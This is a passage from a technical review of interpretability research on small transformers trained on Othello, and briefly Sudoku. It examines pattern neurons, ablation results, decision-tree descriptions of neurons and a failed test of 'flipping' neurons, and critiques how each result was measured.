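The number 1,036 follows from the rules. If m squares lie beyond an empty square in some direction, the line can contain from 1 to m − 1 opposing discs before the player's own disc, which makes m − 1 patterns. A corner has seven squares in each of three directions, which gives 3 × 6 = 18 patterns. Adding up all 64 squares gives 1,036. This total includes 19 patterns for each of the four centre squares, which are occupied from the start and can never be played, so at most 960 patterns can make a move legal. If the percentages refer to the full list, the neurons cover at least 81% of the usable patterns under the strict criteria and almost 98% under the looser ones.

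Coverage counts every pattern equally, however often it occurs. A row of six opposing discs between a corner and the player's own disc adds as much to the total as a single trapped disc in the middle of the board, which is far more common. The share of actual legal moves that pattern neurons can account for might therefore be quite different from 75%.

### Switching off the pattern neurons

A high F1 shows that a neuron's activity follows a pattern, but F1 doesn't measure the neuron's effect on the output. Lin and colleagues tested that effect by ablation. For each pattern neuron, they collected games containing any of its patterns, switched the neuron off, and measured how the probabilities of its move and of all other moves changed. They had selected the neurons by F1 alone, so the ablation was a separate test of the label.

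In layers 3 to 6, the probability of the neuron's own move fell by 1.5% on average, while that of the other moves changed by 0.03%. The second figure adds almost no evidence that these neurons promote their own moves without affecting the others, because the probabilities of all 60 moves must sum to 1. If the figures are percentage points, the 1.5 points that one move loses go to the other 59, which gain about 0.025 points each on average. Any intervention that lowered one move by 1.5 points would produce the same contrast, even if it changed several other moves in opposite directions. The average size of the changes in the other moves' logits would be a better test of whether each neuron affects only one move.

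The 1.5 points are better evidence. In a position with ten legal moves, each should have a probability of about 10%, so one neuron would account for roughly a seventh of its move's probability. The 610 pattern neurons average about ten for each of the 60 moves, and dropout encourages redundancy among them, so removing one at a time probably understates their combined effect. However, Lin and colleagues don't compare these neurons with others from the same layers. They also draw their conclusion about promoting moves only for layers 3 to 5, although the average includes layer 6.

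### Opposite effects in the last layer

Like the pattern neurons in earlier layers, those in layer 7 are active when their move is legal, but these make the model less likely to choose it. Switching one off raised the probability of its move by 15% on average.

A neuron's label depends on its reading weights, while its effect depends on its writing weights, so the two do not contradict each other. Two neurons can be equally active in every position while one adds to a move's logit and the other subtracts from it. F1 is calculated only from the activation, so it puts both kinds of neuron in the same class. Lin and colleagues found that almost all the layer-7 neurons had writing weights with a strongly negative effect (below −0.8) on the logit of the corresponding move.

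The suppressing effect is also much larger. With ten legal moves at 10% each, a 1.5-point fall in one move's probability corresponds to lowering its logit by about 0.18, and a 15-point rise to raising it by about 1.1. Ranking neurons by the absolute size of the ablation effect would therefore tend to put layer-7 neurons first, while ranking them by signed direct logit attribution would put the same neurons last. A reader who saw only the top of the first ranking might conclude that pattern neurons exist mainly to suppress legal moves.

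Lin and colleagues think the suppression comes from the training target. In games of random legal moves, the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability, and adding up evidence for legality doesn't achieve that. Suppose two moves are legal, one through three lines of discs and the other through one. If more pattern neurons are active for the first move, its logit might be 4 while the other's is 2. Softmax would then give them 88% and 12%, when both should have 50%. A neuron in the last layer that activates on the first move's patterns and subtracts 2 from its logit would make the two probabilities equal.

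This is still a hypothesis. Lin and colleagues did not check whether the layer-7 neurons are more active for moves supported by several lines, or whether turning them all off makes the predictions less even. Nanda had already found that the final MLP lowered a correct move's logit, and did so less when he patched an earlier component. He guessed that the layer compensates for dropout. If dropout sometimes removes part of the evidence for a move, subtracting less in those cases keeps the prediction stable. Both accounts could be true. Training the same model without dropout would help to separate them, because it would remove the need for backup without changing the need for equal probabilities.

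The usual measure of the model's skill, how often its top move is illegal, would not settle the question either. Switching off a neuron that suppresses a legal move makes that move more probable, which could worsen the predictions without making any more top moves illegal.

### Clock neurons

Lin and colleagues noticed that some neurons' activity depends more on the move number than on which moves the players have made. They call these clock neurons. One example is L0N18, in the first MLP layer, which is active in certain phases of the game, whatever the moves.

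Knowing the stage of the game helps predict legal moves. A player can place a disc only next to one already on the board, so nobody can reach a corner in the first few moves. Corners and edges become more likely to be legal as the board fills up. Lin and colleagues suggest that clock neurons adjust the scores of such moves as the game progresses. Such a rule is right only on average, so other neurons would have to correct it when a corner becomes available unusually early.

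The model can get the move number from its position encoding, a vector that it adds to each token's vector to mark the token's place in the sequence. Lin and colleagues report evidence that clock neurons respond to this encoding, though they give no measurements. Activity alone can't identify the source of the signal. Every move adds one disc, so there are t + 4 discs on the board after t moves, and a neuron that counted occupied squares would show the same activity as one that reads the position encoding. For a neuron in layer 0, a researcher could multiply its reading weights by each position vector and see whether the results rise and fall with its activity. Changing the position vectors while keeping the moves the same would be a stronger test.

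"More on the move number than on the moves" is also not yet a definition. One way to make it precise is to calculate how much of a neuron's variance the move number explains:

share explained = (variance of the neuron's average activation at each move number) / (total variance of its activation)

A neuron that switches on at move 31 of every game has a share of 1. Pattern neurons would often have a share above 0 too, because many patterns are more common at certain stages. The invented neuron B, for example, is never active in the first half of a game and is active in 20% of positions in the second half, so its share is 0.09 / 0.81, or 0.11. Any count of clock neurons would depend on where between 0.11 and 1 a researcher put the cut-off, and Lin and colleagues give neither a cut-off nor a count. A neuron with a high share also might not track the stage of the game. One that was active on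 every odd move would have a share of 1, but it would be more useful for working out whose turn it is.

The study switched off the pattern neurons but not the clock neurons, and it leaves open how the model uses the clock neurons. If they adjust the logits of corner and edge moves, switching them off should change those logits more than others, and in opposite directions early and late in the game. The layer-7 neurons that Nanda linked to the first move may be a simpler case. There are only four possible opening moves, each with three legal replies, so a few neurons could store the legal replies without tracking the rest of the game.

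## Othello: describing neurons with decision trees

Lin and colleagues started from a full list of board patterns and looked for neurons that match them. Singh and colleagues instead used a standard algorithm to find, for each neuron, a short rule about the board that predicts how active the neuron is. The algorithm can find rules that nobody thought of in advance, but it can only build them from the facts about the board that the researchers supply.

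Those facts cover the state of each square (empty, "mine" or "yours"), the square of the last move, and which discs that move flipped. With 64 squares, this comes to about 320 yes-or-no facts per position. They come from replaying the moves, so they describe the real board rather than the model's internal record of it.

### From a tree to a sentence

A regression tree sorts positions into groups and predicts a neuron's activation as the average for each group. The algorithm first splits all positions in two by a single fact, such as whether C0 is empty, choosing the fact that gives the smallest squared error. It then splits each group again in the same way. Singh and colleagues stopped after four levels of splits, so each tree has at most 16 final groups, or leaves.

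In an invented tree for a neuron similar to L5N1393, the neuron's activation is 2.4 when a diagonal line of discs makes C0 legal, 2.0 when only a line along the row does, and 0 otherwise. Columns are again counted from 0.

```
C0 empty?
  no  -> 0.0
  yes -> D1 yours?
           yes -> E2 mine?
                    yes -> 2.4
                    no  -> C1 yours?
                             yes -> 0.8
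                             no  -> 0.0
           no  -> C1 yours?
                    yes -> C2 mine?
                             yes -> 2.0
                             no  -> 0.0
                    no  -> 0.0
```

To turn a tree into a rule, Singh and colleagues keep the branches that end in high activation. They join the conditions along each branch with AND, and the branches with OR. The two highest leaves of the invented tree give

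(C0 empty AND D1 yours AND E2 mine) OR (C0 empty AND D1 not yours AND C1 yours AND C2 mine)

The neuron is active when the diagonal through D1 or the row through C1 makes C0 a legal move. This summary leaves out the rule's condition "D1 not yours", which is there only because the algorithm tested D1 before C1. The neuron responds to the row regardless of who owns D1. Summarizing a rule this way therefore takes some judgement about which conditions affect the neuron and which come from the order of the tests.

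The leaf with 0.8 shows the limit of four levels. In the positions that reach it, C1 is "yours" and the diagonal is incomplete, so the activation depends only on C2. It is 2.0 in the 40% of these positions where C2 is "mine" and 0 in the rest. A fifth test would separate the two groups, but each branch is limited to four. No four-level tree can exactly represent a rule with two separate lines to the same square, because the rule involves five facts and in some positions all five matter.

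Long lines have the same problem. A pattern with n opposing discs has n + 2 conditions: the empty square, the n discs and the player's own disc at the end. Only patterns with one or two opposing discs fit into a single branch. These are 532 of the 960 patterns that can make a move legal under the rules. The other 45% are less common in play, and a tree may still predict a neuron well from some of the conditions, so the share of neurons affected could be much smaller.

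### How many neurons fit a short rule

Decision trees reach an R² above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%) in layer 5. Singh and colleagues describe this as roughly half of the layer.

At an R² of 0.7, a tree's typical error is the square root of 0.3, or 55% of the neuron's standard deviation. A cut-off of 0.8 would allow a typical error of at most 45%, and a cut-off of 0.9 at most 32%. Raising the cut-off would lower the count, first excluding neurons whose rule is roughly right but leaves out a condition or a second line. A short rule is therefore a good approximation for the 913 neurons counted, but some of their rules are probably incomplete.

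The standard is also much looser than the one Lin and colleagues applied to pattern neurons. If a neuron is on in 5% of positions and off in the rest, and a rule for it produces as many false alarms as misses, then an R² of 0.7 corresponds to an F1 of about 0.85, while an F1 of 0.99 corresponds to an R² of about 0.98. So finding 913 describable neurons in one layer doesn't conflict with finding 610 pattern neurons in the whole model.

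Lack of data is unlikely to explain why the other neurons fall short. Singh and colleagues trained yes-or-no trees, eight levels deep, on 60, 600, 6,000, 12,000 and 30,000 games and tested them on 500 others. Training on more than 6,000 games hardly increased the number of neurons with an F1 above 0.7, so they used 6,000 for the regression trees. Four-level trees have far fewer leaves to estimate, so they should need even less data.

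### Lasso and RIPPER

Singh and colleagues compare decision trees with two other ways of predicting a neuron's activation from the board. One is Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It predicts the activation as a weighted sum of a few facts about the board, so each fact's contribution doesn't depend on the rest of the board.

Lasso is therefore at a disadvantage when a neuron needs several conditions at once. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 when three facts are all true and 0 otherwise, and each fact is true half the time, independently of the others. The best weighted sum adds 0.25 for each true fact and has an R² of only 0.43, while a tree with three levels predicts the neuron perfectly. But a neuron whose activation grows steadily with the number of occupied squares would suit lasso better, because a small tree can check only a few squares. Real neurons have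 something of both, because the input to the GELU, r · x + b, is a weighted sum of whatever the residual stream contains, and the GELU then flattens everything below zero. If tree and lasso do equally well on a neuron, it is hard to justify calling it a detector of a combination.

RIPPER is an algorithm that learns a list of rules for predicting whether a neuron is on. Each rule is a set of conditions joined by AND. The rules resemble those from a decision tree, but they do not all have to begin with the same test. RIPPER predicts only on or off, so it discards the difference between a weak and a strong response.

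Singh and colleagues used RIPPER mainly to find out which facts matter for a neuron. They gave each fact f the weight

w(f) = Σ F1 × (1 / length of the rule) × (1 / rank^0.7)

where the sum runs over all the rules that contain f, F1 measures how well the whole list predicts when the neuron is on, and the rank is the rule's place in the list. If F1 is 0.9, a fact gets 0.30 for appearing in the first rule when that rule has three conditions, and 0.18 for appearing in a second rule of the same length. They kept only the facts whose weight was at least two standard deviations above the average. The exponent of 0.7 and the limit of two standard deviations are both choices, and a smaller exponent would let in more facts from rules far down the list.

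### Where the researchers' choices enter

Singh and colleagues set the threshold for calling a neuron "on" in two ways. In one version of the analysis, a neuron is on when its activation exceeds a tenth of its peak. In another, the threshold comes from Otsu's method, which splits the activations into a low and a high group so that the values within each group are as close together as possible. This threshold usually lies about midway between the two groups' averages.

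The choice of threshold changes the rule for the invented neuron. If its peak activation is 3.0, a tenth of that is 0.3, while Otsu's threshold would be around 1.1, halfway between 0 and the average of the high values. Otsu's threshold keeps the two branches of the tree that end in 2.4 and 2.0. The lower threshold also keeps the leaf with 0.8, which adds a third set of conditions to the rule: C0 empty, D1 yours, E2 not mine, C1 yours. A reader might mistake this set for a separate pattern that the neuron detects, but it is only a mixture of cases that the tree couldn't split further because of its size limit.

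A low threshold can also help by keeping a neuron's weaker responses. If a neuron responds strongly to one line of discs and weakly to another, Otsu's method may put the weak responses in the low group, and the description then omits the second line. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, which studies networks that do not play games, found that some neurons have several roles and that researchers who look only at the highest activations miss some of those roles. Regression trees avoid this problem during fitting because they predict the activation itself, but it returns when someone has to decide which leaves count as high.

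Singh and colleagues also used linear probes to get a reference for the facts that a tree or RIPPER finds in a neuron's activity. They computed the cosine similarity between each neuron's reading weights and the probe directions for "mine", "empty", "yours", "flipped" and "just played" on every square, then kept the values more than two standard deviations from the mean. These values correspond to the facts that the neuron seems to read, according to its weights.

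This reference is also imperfect, because about 4.6% of values in a normal distribution lie more than two standard deviations from the mean. Among 320 similarities, that would be about 15, even for a neuron that reads nothing in particular from the board. Two lists could also disagree because the neuron reads a square that rarely affects its activation in real games, or because the tree uses a fact that is only correlated with the one the neuron reads.

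The comparison also assumes that the model keeps only one record of the board for neurons to read. Singh and colleagues tested this by training a linear probe for each square on the residual stream after layer 5, using 50,000 games. The probes were 99.4% accurate on 10,000 other games. They then removed the probes' directions from the residual stream and trained new probes on what was left, which were 33% accurate, the chance level for three states. A second linear record would have let the new probes score above chance, so there seems to be only one at that point in the model. A non-linear record could still exist.

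Like F1, trees ignore a neuron's output weights, whereas direct probe attribution multiplies the neuron's activation by the match between those weights and a probe direction. When Singh and colleagues ranked neurons by how well their trees fit "G2 was flipped", the outputs of the top two neurons represented the opponent owning G2, but those of the next two represented something else about that square.

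### Replacing a layer with its trees

Singh and colleagues tested their descriptions with two interventions. In the first, they replaced every neuron's activation in a layer with the trees' predictions and ran the rest of the model as usual. If the trees capture what matters about the layer, the model should still predict legal moves.

Mean ablation is the natural comparison for this test. A decision tree with no branches predicts the neuron's average activation in every position, so replacing a layer with such trees is the same as setting every neuron to its mean. Trees with branches can then be measured by the share of the damage from mean ablation that they prevent.

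The test is hard because it includes the 1,135 neurons in layer 5 whose trees have an R² of 0.7 or less. It is also sensitive to whether the trees make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 neurons all write to the logit of C5, and each tree causes a typical error of 0.1 in that logit. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel and their sum is typically about 1. If every tree misses the same long line of discs, the errors add up to 10. R² would be the same in both cases because it scores each neuron separately.

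*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* used a similar test, replacing each neuron's activations with the ones its explanation predicts. Existing explanations did poorly, and the paper's new ones scored more than three times as high. The result is a reason to doubt that a plausible label predicts a neuron's activations well enough to replace them, although the networks tested were not game models.

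### Switching off the neurons for one pattern

A successful replacement shows that a set of trees is good enough as a whole, but not that the neurons labelled with a particular pattern are the ones the model uses for that pattern. For the second test, Singh and colleagues picked a square and a three-square pattern that makes it a legal move. They set the neurons whose trees match the pattern to zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the move when the pattern was present. They then compared this with how much worse it became when a different pattern, the control, made the same square legal.

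The control is well chosen because switching off neurons that simply promoted the move, or only registered that the square is empty, should do as much damage with either pattern. A larger effect for the targeted pattern means the neurons depend on that particular line of discs. One pattern was always a diagonal pointing towards the middle of the board, and the other was a row or column. Singh and colleagues matched them for distance from the four centre squares and chose the target at random. Without the matching, the effect might be larger only because the targeted pattern was more common, or more likely to occur at a stage of the game when the model is less certain.

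The test also allows for redundancy, because it sets all the neurons for a pattern to zero together. Zero is a reasonable replacement because a pattern neuron's activation is close to zero in most positions.

Singh and colleagues summarise the result as a 5- to 10-fold stronger effect on the targeted pattern. For the 48 outer squares, those outside the central four-by-four block, the ratio depends heavily on how one measures the damage:

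| Measure of damage to the move | Targeted pattern compared with control |
|---|---|
| Average fall in logit | about 2.7 times |
| Average fall in probability | about 2 times |
| Probability falls below 5% of its original value | about 6 times as often |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | about 10 times as often |

All four rows come from the same ablations. They differ because the softmax function and the thresholds affect large and small changes differently. Suppose a move has a probability of 10%, and the ablation lowers its logit by 2.7 with the targeted pattern and by 1.0 with the control. If the other logits stay the same, the probability falls to 0.7% with the targeted pattern and 3.9% with the control. The losses are 9.3 and 6.1 percentage points, a ratio of only 1.5. A probability of 10% cannot fall by more than 10 points, so the measure compresses large effects.

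Thresholds have the opposite effect. For the same move, the logit must drop by about 3.1 for the probability to fall below 5% of its original value, and by about 4.7 for it to fall below 1%. Suppose the drops are normally distributed across positions, with a standard deviation of 1.5 and a mean of 2.7 for the targeted pattern and 1.0 for the control. About 39% of the targeted cases and 8% of the control cases then pass the first threshold, a ratio of 5. About 9% and 0.7% pass the second, a ratio of 13, even though the neurons are the same.

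The logit ratio of 2.7 is the best guide to how specific these neurons are, because a neuron's contribution adds directly to the logit. By this measure, the damage with the control pattern is still over a third of the damage with the targeted pattern. Neurons that respond to several lines for the same move would produce this result, as would neurons that partly depend on the square being empty. The probability ratio is most relevant to the average effect on predictions, and by that measure the damage with the control pattern is half as large. The ratios of 6 and 10 support a narrower claim, that the model almost entirely loses a move far more often when the targeted pattern is present, so quoting them alone would make the neurons seem more specialised than they are.

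Singh and colleagues call a prediction accurate if the move stays among the model's top N, where N is the number of legal moves, so a move can lose most of its probability and still count as accurate. In one of their examples, the ablation lowered the logit of D1 from 8.56 to 4.05. If the other logits didn't change, the probability of D1 fell to between 1 and 2% of its original value, well past the 5% threshold. But the illegal moves had logits of only about 2.2, so D1 remained in the top N and the prediction counts as accurate. The prediction also counts as accurate in a second example, where D1 ended at 2.60 and the illegal moves at 2.26. In a third, D1 dropped to 1.61, below some illegal moves, and the prediction counts as wrong.

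The first example also shows that a group of neurons can have a much larger effect than a single neuron. The logit fell by 4.5, about 25 times the 0.18 that corresponds to the average effect of switching off one pattern neuron in the earlier study. The example was chosen for illustration, so it may not be typical.

### Neurons without a short rule

More than half of the neurons in layer 5 have no tree that passes the cut-off. Singh and colleagues suggest that these neurons take part in computations that are more spread out or don't follow rules, but the evidence also fits other explanations.

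Some neurons may follow rules that are too long for a tree with four levels. For example, a neuron that responds to four different lines for one move could follow a consistent rule and still score poorly. Deeper trees would settle this, but their rules would be harder to read. A tree with eight levels can have 256 leaves, and a rule with dozens of branches is too complicated to be much use as a description.

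Other neurons may depend on a quantity, such as the number of discs on the board or the move number. A neuron that tracks the move number is simple to describe, but hard to express in terms of the state of four squares. Adding the move number to the list of facts might make some of the unexplained neurons easy to describe. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, fitted trees to units that a second network extracts from a model of six-by-six Othello, and attributed the unexplained units mainly to facts missing from the input and less to the limits of the trees. Missing facts may well be why some neurons are unexplained in the full-size game too, although the extracted units are not neurons.

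A low R² can also be misleading when a neuron is rarely active. GELU still gives it small negative values that vary slightly between positions. If these variations make up most of the neuron's variance, a tree that fails to predict them gets a low score, even though they may have no effect on the model's moves.

If neither longer rules nor more facts help, the computation may be spread across groups of neurons. Each neuron might carry a small part of several signals, which become clear only when a later layer adds the outputs of many neurons together. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that trees fitted to single neurons can miss this, and propose fitting them to combinations of neurons or to facts that span several moves. Maar's *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025) lends the idea some support, as it proposes and then disproves a theory of how the MLP layers work out which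 discs flip.

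## Othello: neurons that update the board, and a classification that failed its test

Pattern neurons use the model's record of the board to score moves. Researchers know much less about the neurons that help produce that record. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* is about L1N421, a neuron in the second MLP layer and one of the few that anyone has followed from input to output. If a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, L1N421 shifts the record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

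A4 is on the edge of the board, and the other three squares come next in its column. Discs that the last player just captured should become "yours", since the other player moves next.

### What makes L1N421 active

The note begins with one square, C4, at the sixth move of one game. After layer 0, a linear probe gave "mine" and "yours" about equal probability for C4. After layer 1, it correctly gave "yours". To find the cause, the note measures how far each component moved the residual stream along the "C4 is mine" direction. Layer 1's attention heads contributed +0.19 and its MLP contributed −0.77.

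L1N421 accounted for about 37% of the change, and L1N1845 and L1N865 together accounted for about 30%. The latter two are rarely active and also move several squares in the same column towards "yours". The note's percentages are shares of a sum, calculated without switching off any of the neurons.

Applying the same method to the neuron's reading weights shows what activated it. The table, which leaves out the neuron's bias, compares this game with another in which B4 was still empty when a player took A4.

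| Source of L1N421's input | B4 occupied | B4 empty |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for the move A4 and its place in the game | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| Attention heads in layer 0 | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| MLP in layer 0 | 1.12 | −0.58 |
| Attention heads in layer 1 | −0.08 | −0.31 |
| Total | 3.54 | 0.48 |

In the first game, most of the layer-0 MLP's contribution came from L0N260, a neuron that is active when a player has just taken A4. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* found what seems to be exactly one such "move detector" in layer 0 for each of the 60 playable squares. For each move of one game, the paper picked the neuron that contributed most to recording the new square as occupied. The neuron counted as a detector only if its contribution was over 100 times the average size for the layer and it made no large contribution at other moves. The same neurons detected the same squares in the other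 games checked by hand.

L0N260 and the vector for the move together supply about 60% of L1N421's input in the first game. L1N421 accounts for 37% of the change in C4, so the rule "A4 was just played" explains 20 to 25% of that change.

L0N377 helps keep L1N421 inactive when B4 is empty. It is active when a player takes A4 before anyone has taken B4, and its output strongly lowers L1N421's input. If B4 is already occupied, three attention heads in layer 0 pass that information to L0N377 and switch it off, so L1N421 can become active.

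This account is incomplete. In the table, the contribution of the layer-0 attention heads also fell, from 1.50 to 0.20, nearly half of the total drop. The note does not explain this part, which goes directly to L1N421 without passing through L0N377. It also does not trace how an empty C4 keeps the neuron inactive.

### When the rule is wrong

The note checked the neuron in 50 games. It was inactive at the move to A4 in six of them, the same six in which B4 or C4 was empty. In seven of the other 44, at least one of the two squares was "mine", so the neuron pushed the record in the wrong direction. Its update was correct for both squares in the remaining 37, or 84% of the games in which it was active.

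The rules of Othello explain why a neuron that ignores the colours of the discs does so well. D4 and E4 are occupied from the start, so once B4 and C4 are occupied too, the column has no gap between A4 and E4. There are then three possibilities:

- B4 held an opposing disc, and one of the mover's own discs lies further down the unbroken column. The move flips every disc in between, and both B4 and C4 end up as "yours".
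- B4 held an opposing disc, but no disc of the mover's closes the line. Every disc from B4 to E4 must then be the opponent's, and both squares stay "mine".
- B4 already belonged to the mover. Nothing in the column flips, so C4 may be either "mine" or "yours".

The neuron's errors can therefore involve both squares or C4 alone, but never B4 alone. Of the seven errors, two involved both squares and five involved only C4.

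In all seven games, the probe gave the right answer for these squares by layer 4, so other components must have corrected the error. L1N421 is hard to label. It correctly detected "A4 just played, B4 and C4 occupied" at every move to A4 in the 50 games, but it would often be wrong as a detector of discs that have changed colour, because it is also active when B4 and C4 already belonged to the player who moved.

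### Flipping neurons

In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a write-up of his bachelor's thesis project, Maar tried to classify such neurons across the whole model. He started with the attention heads, most of which attend mainly to one player's earlier moves. He proposed that they copy each disc's colour from those earlier positions, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. Across 64,000 games, a simplified version of the attention layers based on this idea matched the real ones on the colour of 81.8% of the occupied squares. The MLPs would then only have to add the new disc and flip the captured ones.

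Maar used the "flipped" probe of Nanda and colleagues to see which discs the model treats as flipped. The probe's F1 rises from 74.8% at the start of the network to a peak of 97.1%. The model also uses the probe's direction to predict moves. When Nanda and colleagues subtracted this direction for one flipped disc, the predicted moves averaged 0.486 errors relative to the board without that flip, down from 1.686 before the edit.

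In one of Maar's examples, the attention heads of layer 1 recorded D3 as "mine", and the MLP then changed it to "flipped" and "yours". Direct attribution to the "D3 is flipped" direction identified a single neuron, L1N1411, as the cause. Its reading weights matched a disc just placed on F5, G6 or H7 that captures the diagonal line, including D3, up to C2, which is already "yours". (Maar counts columns from 0, so H7 is a corner.)

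He then wrote a rule for each possible capture, defined by the end tile that is already "yours", the direction, and the number of discs to flip, from one to six. L1N1411 fits three of these rules, which share an end tile and direction but flip two, three or four discs. There are 960 rules, one for each usable board pattern, because each pattern makes a move legal and playing that move flips the discs in the pattern.

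Over 10,000 games, Maar compared each neuron's mean activation when a rule applied with its mean when the rule did not. He assigned the neuron to the rule if the difference was above 0.17. He chose this threshold because GELU never falls below about −0.17, and he took a larger difference to suggest that the neuron is positive when the rule applies and negative otherwise.

Only the first half of that claim follows. A mean that starts at −0.17 or higher and rises by more than 0.17 must end above zero, but it doesn't have to start below zero. For example, a neuron that averages 1.0 without the rule and 1.2 with it also passes the test.

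A large difference also doesn't show that the neuron responds to the capture itself. For example, a clock neuron might have an activation of 0 in the first half of the game and 1 in the second. If 80% of the positions where a rule applies come from the second half, compared with 50% of the others, the difference is 0.3, and the neuron is assigned to the rule. In each layer, most rules had few or no neurons, but some had a great many, especially in later layers.

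### The test

If the flipping neurons are responsible for flipping discs, the model should still flip the right ones when the other neurons carry no information. For each move, Maar's program identified which rules applied, left the neurons assigned to those rules unchanged, and set every other neuron to its average activation. He then applied the "flipped" probe to the residual stream after the layer and compared the result with the normal run.

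He counted only squares whose status changed between "flipped" and "not flipped" in that layer of the normal run, because an MLP that did nothing could get the other squares right. As a baseline, he set all the neurons to their averages. This baseline can still get some changes right because the attention heads still work as usual.

Keeping only the flipping neurons was no better than ablating every neuron, except in later layers, where so many neurons belonged to the rules that much of the MLP remained intact. Maar also set each flipping neuron to its average activation over positions where its rule applied, but the results still did not support the theory.

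Maar had expected the test to succeed because he had seen many neurons whose weights looked like flipping rules. In two randomly chosen examples, direct attribution had traced a flip to a single neuron with the expected weights, and the one he tried in the ablation program worked.

### Possible reasons for the failure

Maar says that his cut-off could have been stricter, which would have removed more neurons. A loose cut-off adds neurons that have little to do with a rule, but that alone is unlikely to explain the result. Keeping every neuron would reproduce the normal run, and the test did best in the layers where it kept the most neurons. The extra neurons could worsen the result only if they pushed the record in the wrong direction while the neurons that normally balance them were ablated.

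A bigger problem is that the score, like F1, ignores the writing weights, so a neuron can belong to a rule without writing anything about flipped discs, as with some of the G2 neurons Singh and colleagues found. Another neuron might write strongly in the "flipped" direction but miss the cut-off because its activation changes by only 0.1. Maar had found L1N1411 by direct attribution to the probe, and choosing all the neurons that way would have been a closer test of the theory his examples suggested.

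The test may also have failed because it left out neurons that work together with the ones it kept, as the figures for L1N421 illustrate. Suppose a probe's score for "flipped" is −1 with all neurons ablated and +1 in the normal run, and any score above zero counts as "flipped". Restoring one neuron that accounts for 37% of the difference raises the score to −0.26, so the answer is still "not flipped". Restoring three that account for 67% raises it to +0.34, and the answer changes. A test that counts only right and wrong answers can therefore show no improvement over the baseline even if the neurons it keeps account for over a third of the difference.

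Corrections make this worse. When a layer changes a square from "flipped" to "not flipped", it is usually fixing an earlier mistake, like those L1N421 makes. No rule applies to that square, so the test ablates the neurons that make the correction. Even if Maar's theory of flips were right, keeping the flipping neurons would not help with such squares. It should still help with real flips, so the improvement would be smaller but would not disappear.

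He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a flip in terms of features, which are directions in the residual stream, rather than neurons. They trained a smaller Othello model, with 6 layers and 1.2 million parameters, then trained a second network to break each layer's output into these features. In their example, a feature written by the MLP of layer 1 indicates that a disc has flipped. It depends mainly on three features from the attention heads of layer 0, one for each of three consecutive moves along a line. Those heads also supply the colours, and the MLP combines the three features like a logical AND.

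Many neurons can contribute to one such direction, so a flipping rule could exist even if no small set of neurons implements it. However, the example comes from a single game, and He and colleagues trace contributions without ablating anything. They also trained their model without dropout and still found many features with the same or nearly the same meaning, so dropout may not be the only cause of redundancy in Othello models.

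The ablation may also have disturbed the model too much, which He et al. raise as a general objection to such interventions. Neurons in the same layer don't take input from each other, so averaging some of them leaves the others' activations unchanged. But averaging neurons in earlier layers changes the input to later ones, and a flipping neuron might then no longer respond. Maar's variant with fixed activations should have avoided that problem for the neurons it kept, but it failed too, so disturbance seems a less likely explanation than missing helpers.

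Maar also says his code may contain a mistake, since he checked only the L1N1411 example thoroughly. That example worked, so the program is less likely to be completely broken, but it could still mishandle other directions or several rules at once.

The theory itself may be wrong. Maar calls his result mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules, and notes that he tested only one specific set of rules. Singh and colleagues go further and cite his work as identifying "flip" circuits that explicitly do not follow rules. The failed test doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because it can't distinguish a wrong set of rules from a poor choice of neurons. Maar suggests next studying a single tile or rule and looking at the cases where the ablation goes wrong. Measuring how far the probe's score moves, not just whether its prediction changes, would also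 reveal partial effects.

### Removing the direct output of six layers

The result of another experiment by Maar affects how researchers should rank neurons. The last MLP's input is normally everything earlier layers have added to the residual stream at the current position, plus the output of layer 7's attention heads. Maar replaced that input with only two terms, the residual stream after layer 0 and the normal output of layer 7's attention heads. This removed everything layers 1 to 6 had written at that position, including the output of the pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6.

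On 1,024 games of about 60 moves each, the share of illegal top moves rose only from 0.007% to 0.061%, or from roughly 4 errors to 37. The F1 of the model's predictions fell from 0.993 to 0.961, which is a clearer sign of damage, although the model still did well.

Layers 1 to 6 were still active. The attention heads of layer 7 had read the complete residual stream, at the current position and earlier ones, and could pass information from those layers to the last MLP. Maar also tried mean-ablating some middle layers early in the sequence and some early layers late in it, and performance fell.

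It is unclear what the heads pass on. It could be the board, which Hazineh and colleagues found to be final by the middle layers and available to later layers. It could also be the move scores, which are nearly complete after layer 6. When Nanda and colleagues skipped layer 7 and applied the unembedding directly, the top move was illegal in only 0.4% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the full model.

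Information from the middle layers can therefore reach the logits by two routes, directly through the residual stream or through the attention heads of layer 7, and either one alone is almost enough for the model's top move to be legal. Direct logit attribution measures only the direct route. A pattern neuron in layer 5 may rank near the top because it adds a lot to a move's logit, even though the model could do without that direct contribution. Another neuron may rank near the bottom even though layer 7's attention heads depend on its output.

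Maar's result means that a high rank under direct attribution is weak evidence that the model depends on the neuron. Direct attribution isn't wrong, since the contributions it measures are part of the logits in a normal run. Ablating the neuron twice, once with the output of layer 7's attention heads held fixed and once with it allowed to change, would show how much of the neuron's effect passes through those heads.

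## Sudoku: neurons for cells with one possible digit

In Sudoku, each cell of a nine-by-nine grid holds a digit from 1 to 9, and no digit may appear twice in a row, a column or one of the nine three-by-three boxes. The puzzle supplies some of the digits, called clues. An empty cell's candidates are the digits that do not yet appear in its row, column or box. Suppose the cell in row 2, column 6 is empty. Its row contains 1 and 6, its column contains 2, 3, 4 and 5, and its box contains 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The only digit missing from all three is 8, so 8 must go in the cell. A cell with only one candidate is called a naked single.

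In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained a transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles and found a small set of neurons in its last layer that detect naked singles, which are cells with only one possible digit. Each neuron responds to one cell, and switching it off has a far larger effect than switching off a typical pattern neuron in an Othello model.

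### Training on solving traces

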